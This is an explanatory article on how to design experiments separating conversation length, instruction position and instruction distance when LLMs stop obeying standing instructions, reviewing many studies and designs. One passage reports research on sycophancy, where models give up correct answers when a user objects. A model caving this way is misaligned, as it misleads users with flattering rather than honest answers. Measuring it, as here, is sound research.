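# Manipulating conversation length and instruction distance in experiments on instruction following

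## Why a falling compliance curve does not show that length caused the fall

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Users often give a model an instruction meant to apply to every later reply, such as to answer in French, never use bullet points, or keep it short. Models tend to follow these standing instructions less reliably late in a conversation than early in it. The cause is much less settled, because in ordinary use a conversation's length grows together with several other things that could also reduce compliance. Finding out which one matters requires an experiment that varies them separately.

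Suppose a user planning a holiday in Lisbon opens with "Keep every answer to three sentences or fewer. What currency do they use there?" and gets a one-sentence answer. The conversation moves on to hotels, trams and food. At turn 8 the user asks for all prices in dollars as well as euros, and at turn 12 the user asks the assistant to stop suggesting museums. At turn 14 the assistant writes five sentences, and the user does not object. At turn 20 the user asks how the earthquake of 1755 changed the city, its government and European philosophy, and the assistant writes eleven sentences.

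At turn 20, the model wrote eleven sentences despite a three-sentence limit. But by then the topic had also changed, the question was much harder to answer in three sentences than the first one, the number of standing instructions had risen from one to three, and an earlier reply had already broken the limit. Any of these might have produced the eleven-sentence reply in a much shorter conversation.

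### Terms and scoring

The three-sentence limit is a *constraint*, an instruction meant to hold for later replies. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply, and a *token* is the unit of text a model reads, often a short word or part of a word. The *test request* is the final user message, and the experimenter scores the reply to it. *Compliance* means satisfying the constraint, and the compliance rate is the share of replies that do. *Compliance decay* is a fall in that rate as a conversation gets longer.

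*Conversation length* is the number of turns or tokens in the model's context when it writes the tested reply. *Instruction position* is how far the constraint is from the start of the conversation, and *instruction distance* is the number of turns or tokens between the latest statement of the constraint and the test request. In the Lisbon conversation, the instruction distance is 18 turns. If the user had restated the limit at turn 15, the distance would have shrunk to four turns, but the conversation would have stayed about the same length. Experimenters change these quantities by inserting *filler turns*, which serve no other purpose, and they call each version of the conversation an *arm*. A *confound* is anything that changes along with the variable under study and could explain the result.

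A program or a second language model, called a *model judge*, usually scores the replies. A program can count sentences or search for a forbidden word, and it applies its rule consistently but literally. In a study of question answering over long texts, *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) checked a sample of 200 answers and found 36 that string matching had rejected although they were right in substance, for instance because the model wrote "three" and the answer key had "3". Their model judge wrongly rejected 17 of 400. Such errors matter most for compliance curves when they vary with conversation length. If later replies are longer, and a sentence counter treats the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence, the curve will slope down a little even if the model follows the instruction as well as before.

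A high score at turn 1 can also mislead. Almost any model would answer the currency question in one sentence even without a limit, so that reply doesn't show whether the model obeyed the limit. A *no-instruction baseline*, an arm in which the user never states the constraint, measures how often replies satisfy it anyway.

### What else changes as turns go by

Published curves have the same problem as the Lisbon conversation. In the 240 dialogues of *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, met 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. But users also changed and revoked constraints during those dialogues, so the eighth turn tests whether the model has kept track of the changes, which the first turn does not.

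Adding constraints can lower compliance even without a conversation. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put between 10 and 160 rules into a single prompt, had five models write a short essay under them, and checked each rule with a program. Adherence fell as the number of rules rose. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), adherence also falls as turns increase, but constraints accumulate at the same time, so the fall may not be due to length alone.

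The request itself can also affect compliance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested bans on a single word, such as asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris". Replies broke the ban 5% of the time when the question exerted little pull toward the forbidden word and 44% of the time when the pull was strong, a nearly ninefold difference with no filler turns. This effect makes individual transcripts hard to interpret. In one example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, and at turn 17 the model recommended headphones at $349. The paper attributes this to the eight intervening turns. That may be right, but without the same request at turn 10, nobody can separate the effect of those turns from the pull of a question about headphones, for which many of the best-known answers cost several hundred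 dollars.

The set of conversations can also change along the curve, so that later points describe a different population from earlier ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models on follow-up questions from real patients. The first three points of its curve rest on 238 conversations each, the fourth on 109 and the sixth on 40, because most patients had stopped asking. GPT-5 lost 16.2 points between the first question and the second. Drop-out cannot explain that loss, since all 238 conversations were still present, though the questions themselves also differed.

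### A comparison that bundles its causes

Many studies compare a request asked on its own with one at the end of a conversation, rather than measuring a whole curve. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) made this comparison with nine models and a five-sentence limit on answers. In the single-turn arm, one message contains both the limit and a question. In the multi-turn arm, the limit comes first, a conversation on other matters follows, and the last message encourages a long answer. Compliance fell from 96% in the first arm to 63% in the second for GPT-4o, from 93% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini, and only from 96% to 89% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Across 900 paired samples, it fell from 76.4% to 39.6%, far more than chance could produce.

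The gap is real, then. What it measures is harder to pin down, since at least three possible causes change together between the arms:

- The multi-turn arm has more text, and more of it between the limit and the test request.
- That text has content of its own, a discussion that may draw the model toward another subject or style.
- The final question differs. GPT-5 wrote the questions for the two arms from separate prompts. Both prompts called for a question that invites a long answer, but nothing made the two questions equal, and the examples in the multi-turn prompt press openly for length, asking for a whole story "in detail" or an entire process.

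The arms also differ in smaller ways. In one, the limit shares a message with the question, while in the other it stands alone and is worded slightly differently. The design does rule out the possibility that the tested model was copying earlier lapses, because GPT-5 also scripted the assistant's earlier replies and was told to keep each one within five sentences. If anything, those short replies should have helped the tested model comply.

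Myung argues that length alone is not the dominant factor and that particular distractors or competing demands probably are. That may be so, but the evidence is thin. The text cites a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that figure comes from a different task, choosing the right software tool for a request. For the sentence limit, the breakdown by length shows no clear trend, with rates of 40% at five turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven. The breakdown also seems to leave out part of the data, since it has no entry for ten turns or for anything beyond eleven, and the rates it lists could hardly average out to 39.6%. The conversations are also short. The generation prompt counts each message from either side as a turn, so its range of 5 to 15 is roughly three to eight turns in the sense used here. A flat curve over that range would provide little evidence about compliance at turn 20, let alone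 turn 50.

### How length came to take the blame

In the influential early paper *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other, each with its own *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes the conversation (such as "Always reply in French"). In each of eight rounds, they replaced the incoming message with a fixed probe question and scored the reply with a short Python function. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, then a strong open model, drifted steadily away from its system prompt, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Because the probe stayed the same from round to round, a harder final request cannot explain the drift, as it might in many later studies.

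However, the rounds were filled with live talk from a second chatbot that had its own instruction. Li and colleagues found that the first chatbot increasingly picked up that instruction as the rounds went by. The added text was therefore a *distractor*, filler that competes with the constraint by resembling or contradicting it, so the experiment varied length and competition at once.

Li and colleagues' favoured explanation was attention decay, in which, as the dialogue grows, the model gives the system prompt a smaller share of its attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, described in the next part). They found such a decline in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that had drifted. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share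 would have declined smoothly, without sharp drops between turns. Li and colleagues report that falling attention and drift occurred together, and they offer the causal link as a hypothesis. When they forced attention back toward the system prompt while the model was writing, compliance rose, but general ability fell somewhat. This gives the hypothesis some support, but extra attention to an instruction would probably raise compliance whatever had lowered it.

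The hypothesis has since become a standard explanation. *DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction to an adjustable degree, still gives attention decay as the reason for instruction drift. Its test compares ten requests asked separately with the same ten asked in one conversation, and the trained model scores 0.65 lower over turns 2 to 10 of the conversation. Using identical requests removes an important confound, but the amount of text and the number of the model's own replies still increase together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

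The other much-cited result, from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), measures whether models eventually solve a task, not whether they comply with a standing constraint. A simulated user gave the instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem in pieces, revealing at most one per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the full instruction came in one message. But this procedure changes when the model gets information as well as how long the conversation is, so at turn 1 the model lacks information it needs and often guesses.

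Their further experiments suggest that revealing a task piece by piece matters more than the number of turns. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. Scores fell with as few as two pieces, sent over only two turns. In a translation task, where each turn added two sentences that could be translated immediately, the two models tested lost nothing. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the last piece before answering, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on piecemeal tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, though the information still came over several turns.

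Gradual disclosure does not explain the whole fall either. Laban and colleagues also tried restating every piece in one last message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, against 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when the same pieces came in a single message with no conversation before it. The model has all the information in both the restated and single-message versions, so the remaining 14 points must come from the earlier turns, either from their length or from what the model wrote in them. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2024 study, tried to separate these two causes. They found that newer models still score lower when a task arrives in pieces, with drops ranging from .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to .224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale of 0 to 1. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it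 write the final answer again. In 264 conversations the score rose by .069, and by .068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. So the content of those replies caused some of the drop and their length, on this evidence, caused almost none. Over the full set of 2,973 conversations, though, the average gain was only .027, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its earlier replies, presumably because some of them held useful work.

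### Rival explanations

The case for length itself rests on how attention works. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each of many *attention heads* assigns a score to every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If a token of the instruction has the score $s^*$ and the other tokens have the scores $s_j$, the instruction token's share is

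$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the share shrinks as text accumulates unless $s^*$ rises enough to compensate. Suppose the instruction token scores 5 and every other token scores 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the instruction token's share among 1,000 other tokens is 148/1,148, or 13%. Among 10,000 it is 1.5%. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution and prove that, in the worst case, the lead a token needs over its rivals grows with the logarithm of the context length. In the example, the instruction token would need a lead 2.3 points larger ($\ln 10$) to keep its share in ten times as much text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that a token must lead by about $\ln N$ to hold half of all the attention among N tokens, which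 is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 9.2 for ten thousand.

The formula is exact for one head, but it is unclear how far it carries over to compliance, because a model combines many heads over many layers and the share of attention an instruction gets doesn't measure how often the model complies with it. Experiments on dilution also tend to introduce other causes. Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and showed the model more and more of the surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply, but the surrounding code was realistic and related to the bug, so each step added plausible distractors as well as length.

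The second explanation is competition, which the same formula shows can reduce the instruction's share of attention much more than added length does. With 1,000 neutral tokens, that share is 13%. Adding 100 more neutral tokens lowers it to 12%, while adding 100 tokens that resemble the instruction, with a score of 4 each, lowers it to 2%. Gao and colleagues measured such scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that do most to retrieve information. They estimated that a token from a misleading passage on the right topic adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as a token of bland filler. When they held the context at 128,000 tokens and varied only its content, much of the loss in accuracy came with the first 10% of misleading text. Length still mattered in their experiments. Once a context held many misleading passages, cutting it from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 helped about equally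 whether they removed misleading passages or random ones. These experiments tested finding facts in documents, so the figure of 340 may not hold for constraints in a chat. Contradictory text can also reduce compliance more simply, because a later message may look like a replacement for an earlier one.

The third explanation is imitation. Language models continue patterns, such as a run of long replies. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, found that compliance was higher after earlier replies that kept the constraint than after replies that broke it. If imitation causes the fall, one chance lapse makes the next more likely, and length matters mostly because a longer conversation gives more opportunities for a first lapse. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents (models that act through software) in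 which even a correct decision on one item makes a violation on a similar item more likely, so the model may be copying the earlier decision rather than the rule behind it.

The last explanation is that late requests may be harder to satisfy within the constraint, or different in kind, and the model would have failed them even at turn 1. Compliance would then fall without any mechanism that builds up over the conversation.

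These explanations can all be partly true of the same conversation, but they predict different results when an experimenter intervenes while keeping the test request the same. Pure dilution predicts that moving the constraint will have no effect, because the formula has no term for position. If a model's scores fall with distance, moving the constraint closer should help. Repeating the instruction distinguishes the explanations least, since almost all of them predict some gain. Dilution predicts roughly how large that gain should be. In the example with 10,000 tokens, a second copy of the instruction raises its share from 1.5% to 2.9%, which is still far below 13%.

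| Explanation | Neutral filler added before the test request | Constraint moved closer to the test request, total length unchanged | Constraint repeated just before the test request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution of attention | Compliance falls as tokens accumulate, whatever they are about | No change if scores ignore position; a rise if they fall with distance | A partial rise |
| Competition from similar or contradictory text | Little change; a sharp fall if distractors take the place of the neutral filler | A rise if the constraint now comes after the competing text | A rise, largest where the filler competes most |
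| Imitation of earlier replies | Depends on the added replies: a rise if they keep the constraint, a fall if they break it | Little change while the same replies stay in view | A limited rise while earlier lapses stay in view |
| Harder or different final request | No change | No change | If any rise, the same in short and long conversations |

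## Setting conversation length, instruction position and instruction distance

Adding filler and moving the constraint look like independent interventions, but each changes more than one thing at once. A conversation with a single standing constraint consists of four stretches of text, so its length in tokens is

$$L = P + I + D + Q$$

Here $P$ is the text before the constraint, $I$ the constraint itself, $D$ the text between the constraint and the test request, and $Q$ the test request. $P$ measures instruction position and $D$ measures instruction distance. Experimenters normally keep the wording of the constraint and the request fixed, so they can set only $P$ and $D$. Any two of length, position and distance therefore determine the third.

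A common design sets only one of them. It puts the constraint first and all the filler after it, so $P = 0$ and $L = I + D + Q$. With a 20-token constraint and a 30-token request, 1,000 tokens of filler give a distance of 1,000 and a length of 1,050, while 8,000 tokens of filler give 8,000 and 8,050. Because length is always distance plus 50, no analysis can separate their effects on compliance, however many conversations the experimenter runs.

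### Filler before and after the constraint

The smallest design that does better puts either 0 or 8,000 tokens of filler before the constraint and either 0 or 8,000 after it. This gives four cells, named here for the constraint's position.

| Cell | Filler before the constraint ($P$) | Filler after the constraint ($D$) | Length ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Early | 0 | 8,000 | 8,050 |
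| Late | 8,000 | 0 | 8,050 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,050 |

Four cells make six pairs, and each pair compares something different.

| Comparison | Length | Position | Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone to early | +8,000 | same | +8,000 | The effect of filler after an opening constraint, as in the common design |
| Alone to late | +8,000 | +8,000 | same | The effect of earlier text when the constraint is fresh |
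| Late to early | same | −8,000 | +8,000 | The effect of moving the constraint away from the request at equal length |
| Late to middle | +8,000 | same | +8,000 | The effect of filler after the constraint when the conversation is already long |
| Early to middle | +8,000 | +8,000 | same | The effect of earlier text when the constraint is already distant |
| Alone to middle | +16,000 | +8,000 | +8,000 | The effect of both blocks of filler together |

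Comparing the late and early cells is the most useful because dilution and distance predict different results for them. Under dilution, as in the softmax example from the previous section, the instruction token would hold about 75% of the attention in the alone cell, 1.8% in both the early and late cells, and 0.9% in the middle cell. If distance mattered instead, the late cell would look like the alone cell, and the early cell would fall below both.

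No row of the table changes only one quantity, and adding cells does not help. At a fixed length, $P + D$ is constant, so every token that leaves the text before the constraint has to join the text after it. "Stating the constraint earlier" and "putting more text between the constraint and the request" then describe the same edit. The problem is just as bad when length varies. Suppose compliance depends on all three quantities in a simple additive way:

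$$y = a + \beta_L L + \beta_P P + \beta_D D$$

Substituting $L = P + D + (I + Q)$ and moving the constant part into $a'$ gives

$$y = a' + (\beta_L + \beta_P)\,P + (\beta_L + \beta_D)\,D$$

An experiment can estimate the two sums in brackets, but it can't split them. Take some invented results, with compliance of 95% in the alone cell, 91% in late and 75% in early. At least three accounts fit them perfectly:

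- Each 8,000 tokens of length costs 4 points, the same amount of distance costs 16, and position has no effect.
- Length has no effect, distance costs 20 points, and a later position costs 4.
- Length costs 20 points, a later position wins back 16, and distance has no effect.

All three also predict 71% in the middle cell, so running that cell would not distinguish between them. Demographers have the same problem separating the effects of age, birth year and calendar year.

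The grid does show that, in this example, 8,000 tokens of filler before the constraint lowered the score by 4 points and 8,000 tokens after it lowered the score by 20. Any stronger conclusion needs an argument from outside the grid, such as a theory of attention that gives position no role. Position effects also may not be gradual, which would make them easier to separate from the effects of distance and length. If the first message has some special standing, the constraint would lose it when a 100-token exchange of greetings is placed in front, while distance would stay the same and length would hardly change.

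The middle cell confounds length with position because it is both the longest and the only one with text on both sides of the constraint. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answering questions from several documents did best when the relevant passage was at the start or end, and worst when it was in the middle. A low score in the middle cell could therefore reflect the constraint's position rather than the extra length. A fifth cell, with 4,000 tokens on each side of the constraint, would be the same length as the early and late cells and would show any drop caused by the middle position.

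The same study tested whether the dip extends to standing rules in the files that tell coding agents how to behave. It crossed five instruction positions with file sizes from 25 to 500 lines, a design that suits the question. Anyone copying it should define position carefully, because the distance from the middle of a file to its end depends on the file's length. It is about 250 lines in a 500-line file and about 12 in a 25-line file.

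*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, includes an experiment that moves an instruction while holding length constant. Models filled in blanks throughout a document by choosing from candidate answers. The instruction and candidates normally came at the end, but the experimenters also placed them in the middle and just after the opening section. Moving them raised accuracy on nearby blanks and lowered it on distant ones, which looks like an effect of distance rather than of one position being better overall. However, the candidates moved together with the instruction, so models may have done better because the candidates were closer. The distance was also between the instruction and a blank inside the document, whereas in a conversation it is between the instruction and a request at the end.

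### Turns and tokens

So far, length has meant the number of tokens, but many studies count turns instead. The number of filler tokens is the number of filler turns multiplied by the tokens in each, so the two counts rise together in natural conversation. An experiment can separate them by crossing the number of turns with the number of tokens per turn.

| | 200 tokens per turn | 800 tokens per turn |
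|---|---|---|
| 10 filler turns | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| 40 filler turns | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

The two 8,000-token cells contain the same amount of text, split into 10 turns in one and 40 in the other. Moving along a row changes the number of tokens but not the number of turns. This still leaves a problem like the one above, because adding turns without adding tokens makes the turns shorter.

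The number of turns could matter apart from the number of tokens, because every added turn brings another change of speaker, another assistant reply that the model may imitate, and usually a new question. The drops in attention between turns that Li and colleagues measured also suggest this. When turns need to be longer, lengthening the user's messages is safer than lengthening the assistant's, since 800-token replies would themselves break a three-sentence limit.

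*MT-PingEval* (2026) varies the number of turns and the number of tokens in games where players hold different information and must pool it by talking. Its main comparison varies the number of turns while keeping the total token budget constant, and a supplementary one covers all combinations of turn and token budgets. With tokens per turn held constant, extra turns brought no consistent gain on three of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved with more turns in the chess task, which the paper attributes to the larger token total letting players describe their boards more fully. The same design can be applied directly to experiments on instruction following, but the results provide little evidence about compliance, because the budgets limit what players may write, whereas filler is text that already exists when the test begins.

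The clearest case in which number of turns and conversation length relate differently to performance comes from speech. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested voice models on 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns. Every model received the same history and produced only the final reply. Scores showed no meaningful relation to the number of turns, but several measures were lower when the user's speech had a longer total duration. Duration stood in for context length because the models convert audio into tokens differently. As duration grew, memory for details from earlier turns declined modestly, and the handling of spoken corrections got worse, though mainly in a handful of recordings longer than five minutes. The clearest decline was in self-coherence, which is whether a model stays consistent with its own earlier statements. Its average pass rate was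 33.3% for conversations with up to a minute of user speech, 20.0% for those with three to five minutes, and 13.3% for those with more than five minutes, though only three conversations were that long.

The study did not assign durations or numbers of turns, so it does not establish that the number of tokens matters and the number of turns does not. Contributors talked to one of two models until it failed and then stopped, so the number of turns measures how long it took to produce a failure. Every conversation therefore ends on a request that a model had already failed, whether at turn 3 or turn 8, and this selection would tend to flatten any trend across turns. Longer recordings may also contain more complicated material. Instruction retention, the score closest to compliance, held steady or even improved as duration grew. Gosai and colleagues suggest that the earlier assistant replies,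 which reviewers had checked, gave the models more correct examples to copy.

A regression on turns and tokens after the experiment, like the one in a three-arm trial described later, can separate their effects only to the extent that the two varied independently. It's better to build that variation into the conversations.

### What else changes when the constraint moves

In a chat, a constraint remains only roughly the same instruction when its position changes, although the grid treats it as identical at every position.

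A system prompt stays at the front of the conversation, so an experimenter who wants the constraint to appear later has to put it in a user message, which changes its role and authority as well as its position. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sets out a ranking in which the system prompt outranks the user, the user outranks the conversation history, and the history outranks tool outputs. But *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes evidence that models often ignore the priority of system over user and fall back on their own preferences, such as for longer outputs. The effect of changing the role is therefore hard to predict, and an experimenter would have to measure it for each model.

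*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) includes one condition with an instruction only in the system prompt and another with the instruction only in the user's message and no system prompt. A conversation experiment could adapt these conditions by stating the constraint in the system prompt in one arm and at the start of the first user message in another. Instruction distance would be nearly the same in both arms, so a difference in compliance would come mainly from the message's role. All the other arms could then keep the constraint in user messages and move it freely.

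*The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed identical instructions in the system prompt, a user message or a tool description, or repeated them. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% for repetition. This range does not isolate the effect of position, because the placements also vary in authority and the repeated version contains more copies of the instruction. The content of the instruction explained about 36% of the variance in compliance, and its placement about 9%. If different constraints fill different cells of a grid, differences between the constraints could easily mask the effect under study, so every constraint should be tested in every cell.

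A late constraint also follows replies that it did not govern. If the user in the Lisbon conversation had first stated the three-sentence limit at turn 15, the fourteen earlier replies could have been any length. In the early cell, the same replies would come after the limit, so long ones would break it and short ones would follow it. Identical filler would therefore show compliance or violation in the early cell but neither in the late one. The problem shrinks if the constraint doesn't apply to the filler. For instance, a reply that mentions no prices neither follows nor breaks a rule about giving prices in dollars. A later section covers how to script the assistant's replies when the constraint does apply to them.

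A literal $D = 0$ puts the constraint and the test request in a single message, as in Myung's single-turn arm, where a limit of three sentences can read as part of the request rather than as a standing rule. It is cleaner to give the constraint its own turn in every cell, followed by the same brief acknowledgement from the assistant. The smallest distance is then a few tokens instead of zero, which hardly affects the arithmetic.

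### Resetting the distance partway through

*SEQUOR* comes closest to varying distance inside long conversations. It uses 200 simulated users, each with a fixed sequence of 50 questions, and runs the same questions under different schedules of constraints. In the "single" schedule, one constraint from turn 1 holds throughout. In the "replace" schedules, a new constraint replaces the previous one every 5 or every 10 turns. In the "add" schedules, new constraints join the old ones at the same intervals, up to three in total. *SEQUOR* tests eleven models and uses a model judge to score each reply by whether it meets all the constraints then in force.

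Replacing an instruction with a new one resets the instruction distance while the conversation keeps growing. With a new constraint every ten turns, average accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. It fell again after each reset, often more steeply than after turn 1.

At turn 41, after 40 turns of conversation, the model followed a freshly stated constraint about as well as at the start. This recovery resembles the comparison between alone and late in the grid, and it suggests that length does little harm when the distance is zero. It also counts against the idea that accuracy falls because later questions are harder. However, the recovery may be partly due to the wording. Each replacement constraint came with an instruction to forget or disregard all earlier constraints, which is more emphatic than simply stating a rule, and it appeared in the same message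 as the question the model had to answer.

The results at the end of the conversation are harder to explain as a simple effect of distance. At turn 50, the single and replace schedules have the same question and the same number of turns, but the constraint is 48 turns back under the single schedule and 8 under replacement. Between turn 1 and turn 50, average accuracy fell by 26.1 points under the single schedule and by 22.7 points under replacement every ten turns, so forty turns of distance made a difference of only about three points. Although the average loss was smaller under replacement, six of the eleven models lost more under it, including GPT-oss-120B (45.5 points against 35.5 under the single schedule), while Gemma3-27B lost far less (19 against 40).

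Several explanations fit. Most of the harm from distance may happen within the first few turns, so that 8 turns are nearly as bad as 48. Distance may do more harm in a conversation that is already long, which the grid would show as a larger loss from late to middle than from alone to early. Or the cancelled constraints may interfere with the current one, since they remain in the context along with replies that followed them. *SEQUOR* can't separate these explanations, because each reset adds a different constraint, an instruction to forget the old one and more replies written under other constraints. The most helpful arm would have 40 turns with no constraint, then introduce the constraint from the single schedule at turn 41.

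The schedules also differ in tokens, even with equal numbers of turns. Conversations averaged 41,000 tokens under the single schedule, 30,000 under replacement every ten turns and 25,000 under replacement every five, presumably because different constraints produce replies of different lengths. The experimenters report that some models ran out of context. When that happened, they dropped the oldest part of the conversation, which in the single schedule contains the constraint. Some late failures may therefore have occurred because the instruction was no longer in the model's context, rather than because the model neglected it. A length experiment should keep its longest conversations well within the smallest context window among its models.

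Adding a new constraint every ten turns produced the steepest fall in accuracy, an average of 65.4 points. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that keeps each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies all three in only 51% of replies. A schedule that gives three constraints together at turn 1 is a fairer comparison, and accuracy there fell by only 37.5 points, though from a lower start. Once three constraints were in force, models did worse when the constraints had arrived one at a time, even though two of the three were then closer to the test request, which is the opposite of what distance alone would predict. One possible reason is that constraints added at turns 11 and 21 come after many replies that did not follow them, whereas constraints given together at turn 1 apply to every reply.

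### Small moves and their controls

Moving an instruction by a single message can change results, and not always in the same direction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up its answer when the user objects. In each trial, the model answers a question and the user then objects. The experimenters placed an instruction about the answer's format in either the question or the objection. Their main score is how often the model gives up its answer, not how often it follows the instruction.

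The effect of an instruction's position in one model appears to be a poor guide to its effect in another. On multiple-choice questions, moving an instruction to answer with a single letter out of the objection and into the question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The wording differed slightly between the two positions, so position may not explain all of the change. The difference between the two models is significant if the correction for multiple testing covers the six main tests, but not if it covers all 41 comparisons in the paper. A version with free-form answers avoided the wording problem by moving a request for a concise response without changing its text. Caving fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B the change was 0.7 points, and an equivalence test confirmed that any effect was smaller than 4.5 points.

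Gupta and colleagues also recorded reply length. With the single-letter instruction in the objection, Llama-3.1-8B's median reply was one character long. With the instruction one message earlier, in the question, the median was 284 characters, compared with 483 with no instruction. Qwen3-4B replied with one character with the instruction in either position. Llama's compliance may have dropped sharply over a single turn, or Llama may have taken the instruction to apply only to the question it came with, which would be a reasonable reading. A constraint meant to last therefore needs explicit wording, such as "in all your replies". Otherwise the experiment can't distinguish forgetting a rule from reading it narrowly.

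Their control for extra words is worth copying. Adding an instruction to the objection also makes the objection longer, so one arm ended the objection with a sentence of similar length in which the user mentions having looked at the question again that evening. This sentence had almost no effect in the two Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B caving rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. The single-letter instruction in the same place gave 80.1%, which is 20.6 points above the arm with no added words but only 10.1 points above the arm with the control sentence, and the smaller difference is not statistically significant. Without the control, the instruction's effect would have looked about twice as large. The control sentence may not be neutral, since it suggests that the user has thought the matter over, but that is a further reason to test what a few added words do by themselves.

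Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, ran the equal-length comparison with larger blocks of text. Models had to find the one misspelled sentence among up to 100 Korean sentences. They added one of four kinds of irrelevant padding to the front or back of the prompt, using the same number of tokens in either position. In the easier version of the task with 100 options, padding lengthened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was identical to three decimal places across all eight combinations of padding type and position. HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy varied by 47 points, and English prose lowered it the most.

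It is unclear how much of that spread comes from placement, because the paper reports only the worse of the two placements for each kind of padding. For English prose, the worse placement lowered HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy by 48 points. Elsewhere the paper reports a 15-point loss for the same model and padding without naming the placement. If that figure is for the other placement, moving the same text changed accuracy by about 33 points. An experiment on position should report the difference between front and back, with its uncertainty, since the equal token counts were meant to isolate that difference. These numbers also should not be used as a measure of compliance, because spotting spelling errors is a very different task from obeying a standing rule.

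A constraint's position within a list also matters. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave seven models writing tasks with lists of 1 to 20 constraints in shuffled order. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the top of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with those further down. The prompts averaged only 222 words, so order had these effects over a very short distance.

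However, the way they measure position can make early constraints look easier to follow than late ones, even if order has no effect. Compliance at position 1 is averaged over lists of every size, while compliance at position 20 comes only from lists of 20, and nearly all the models did worse once a list had more than 15 constraints. Suppose order made no difference, and models kept 90% of constraints in lists of up to 15 and 80% in longer ones. With equal numbers of lists of each size, measured compliance would still be 87.5% at position 1 and 80% from position 16 onward. Some of the advantage for early constraints in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek may therefore come from list size. The advantage for late constraints in the other three models runs against this bias, so it is probably real and may be larger than it looks.

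Comparing positions only within lists of the same size removes the slope. A conversation experiment with several constraints should use the same number of constraints in every cell and rotate their order so that each one appears in each position equally often.

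## Choosing the text that fills the added turns

The grid in the previous section fixed how many tokens of filler each conversation contains and where they go, but not what text to use. An experimenter could put 8,000 tokens between the three-sentence limit and the earthquake question by inserting blank space, random numbers, small talk about the weather, or a request for a detailed essay on Portuguese tiles. These fillers could affect compliance very differently even if their token counts matched exactly. The essay request encourages the model to exceed the limit, and blank space is unlike anything a user would normally send.

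| Kind of filler | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Whether extra tokens with almost no meaning change compliance | Whether ordinary text of the same length would do the same |
| Random words or numbers | Whether visible text that hardly competes with the constraint changes compliance | How the model behaves in a conversation that makes sense |
| Trivia questions | The effect of many short, self-contained turns of known length | The effect of a conversation that develops, with turns that refer back to each other |
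| Everyday dialogue | What is likely to happen in ordinary use | Which feature of the dialogue caused a change |
| Unrelated tasks, such as sums or code | Whether constraints survive demanding interruptions | The effect of length apart from the work and the answer format the tasks require |
| Text that resembles or contradicts the constraint | The effect of competition, if length stays fixed | The effect of length |

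### Whitespace and hidden text

The main evidence that length alone harms performance comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence, such as the values of 50 variables, and a question, such as the sum of three of them. Then they put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. Their other tasks were school mathematics, short programs, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

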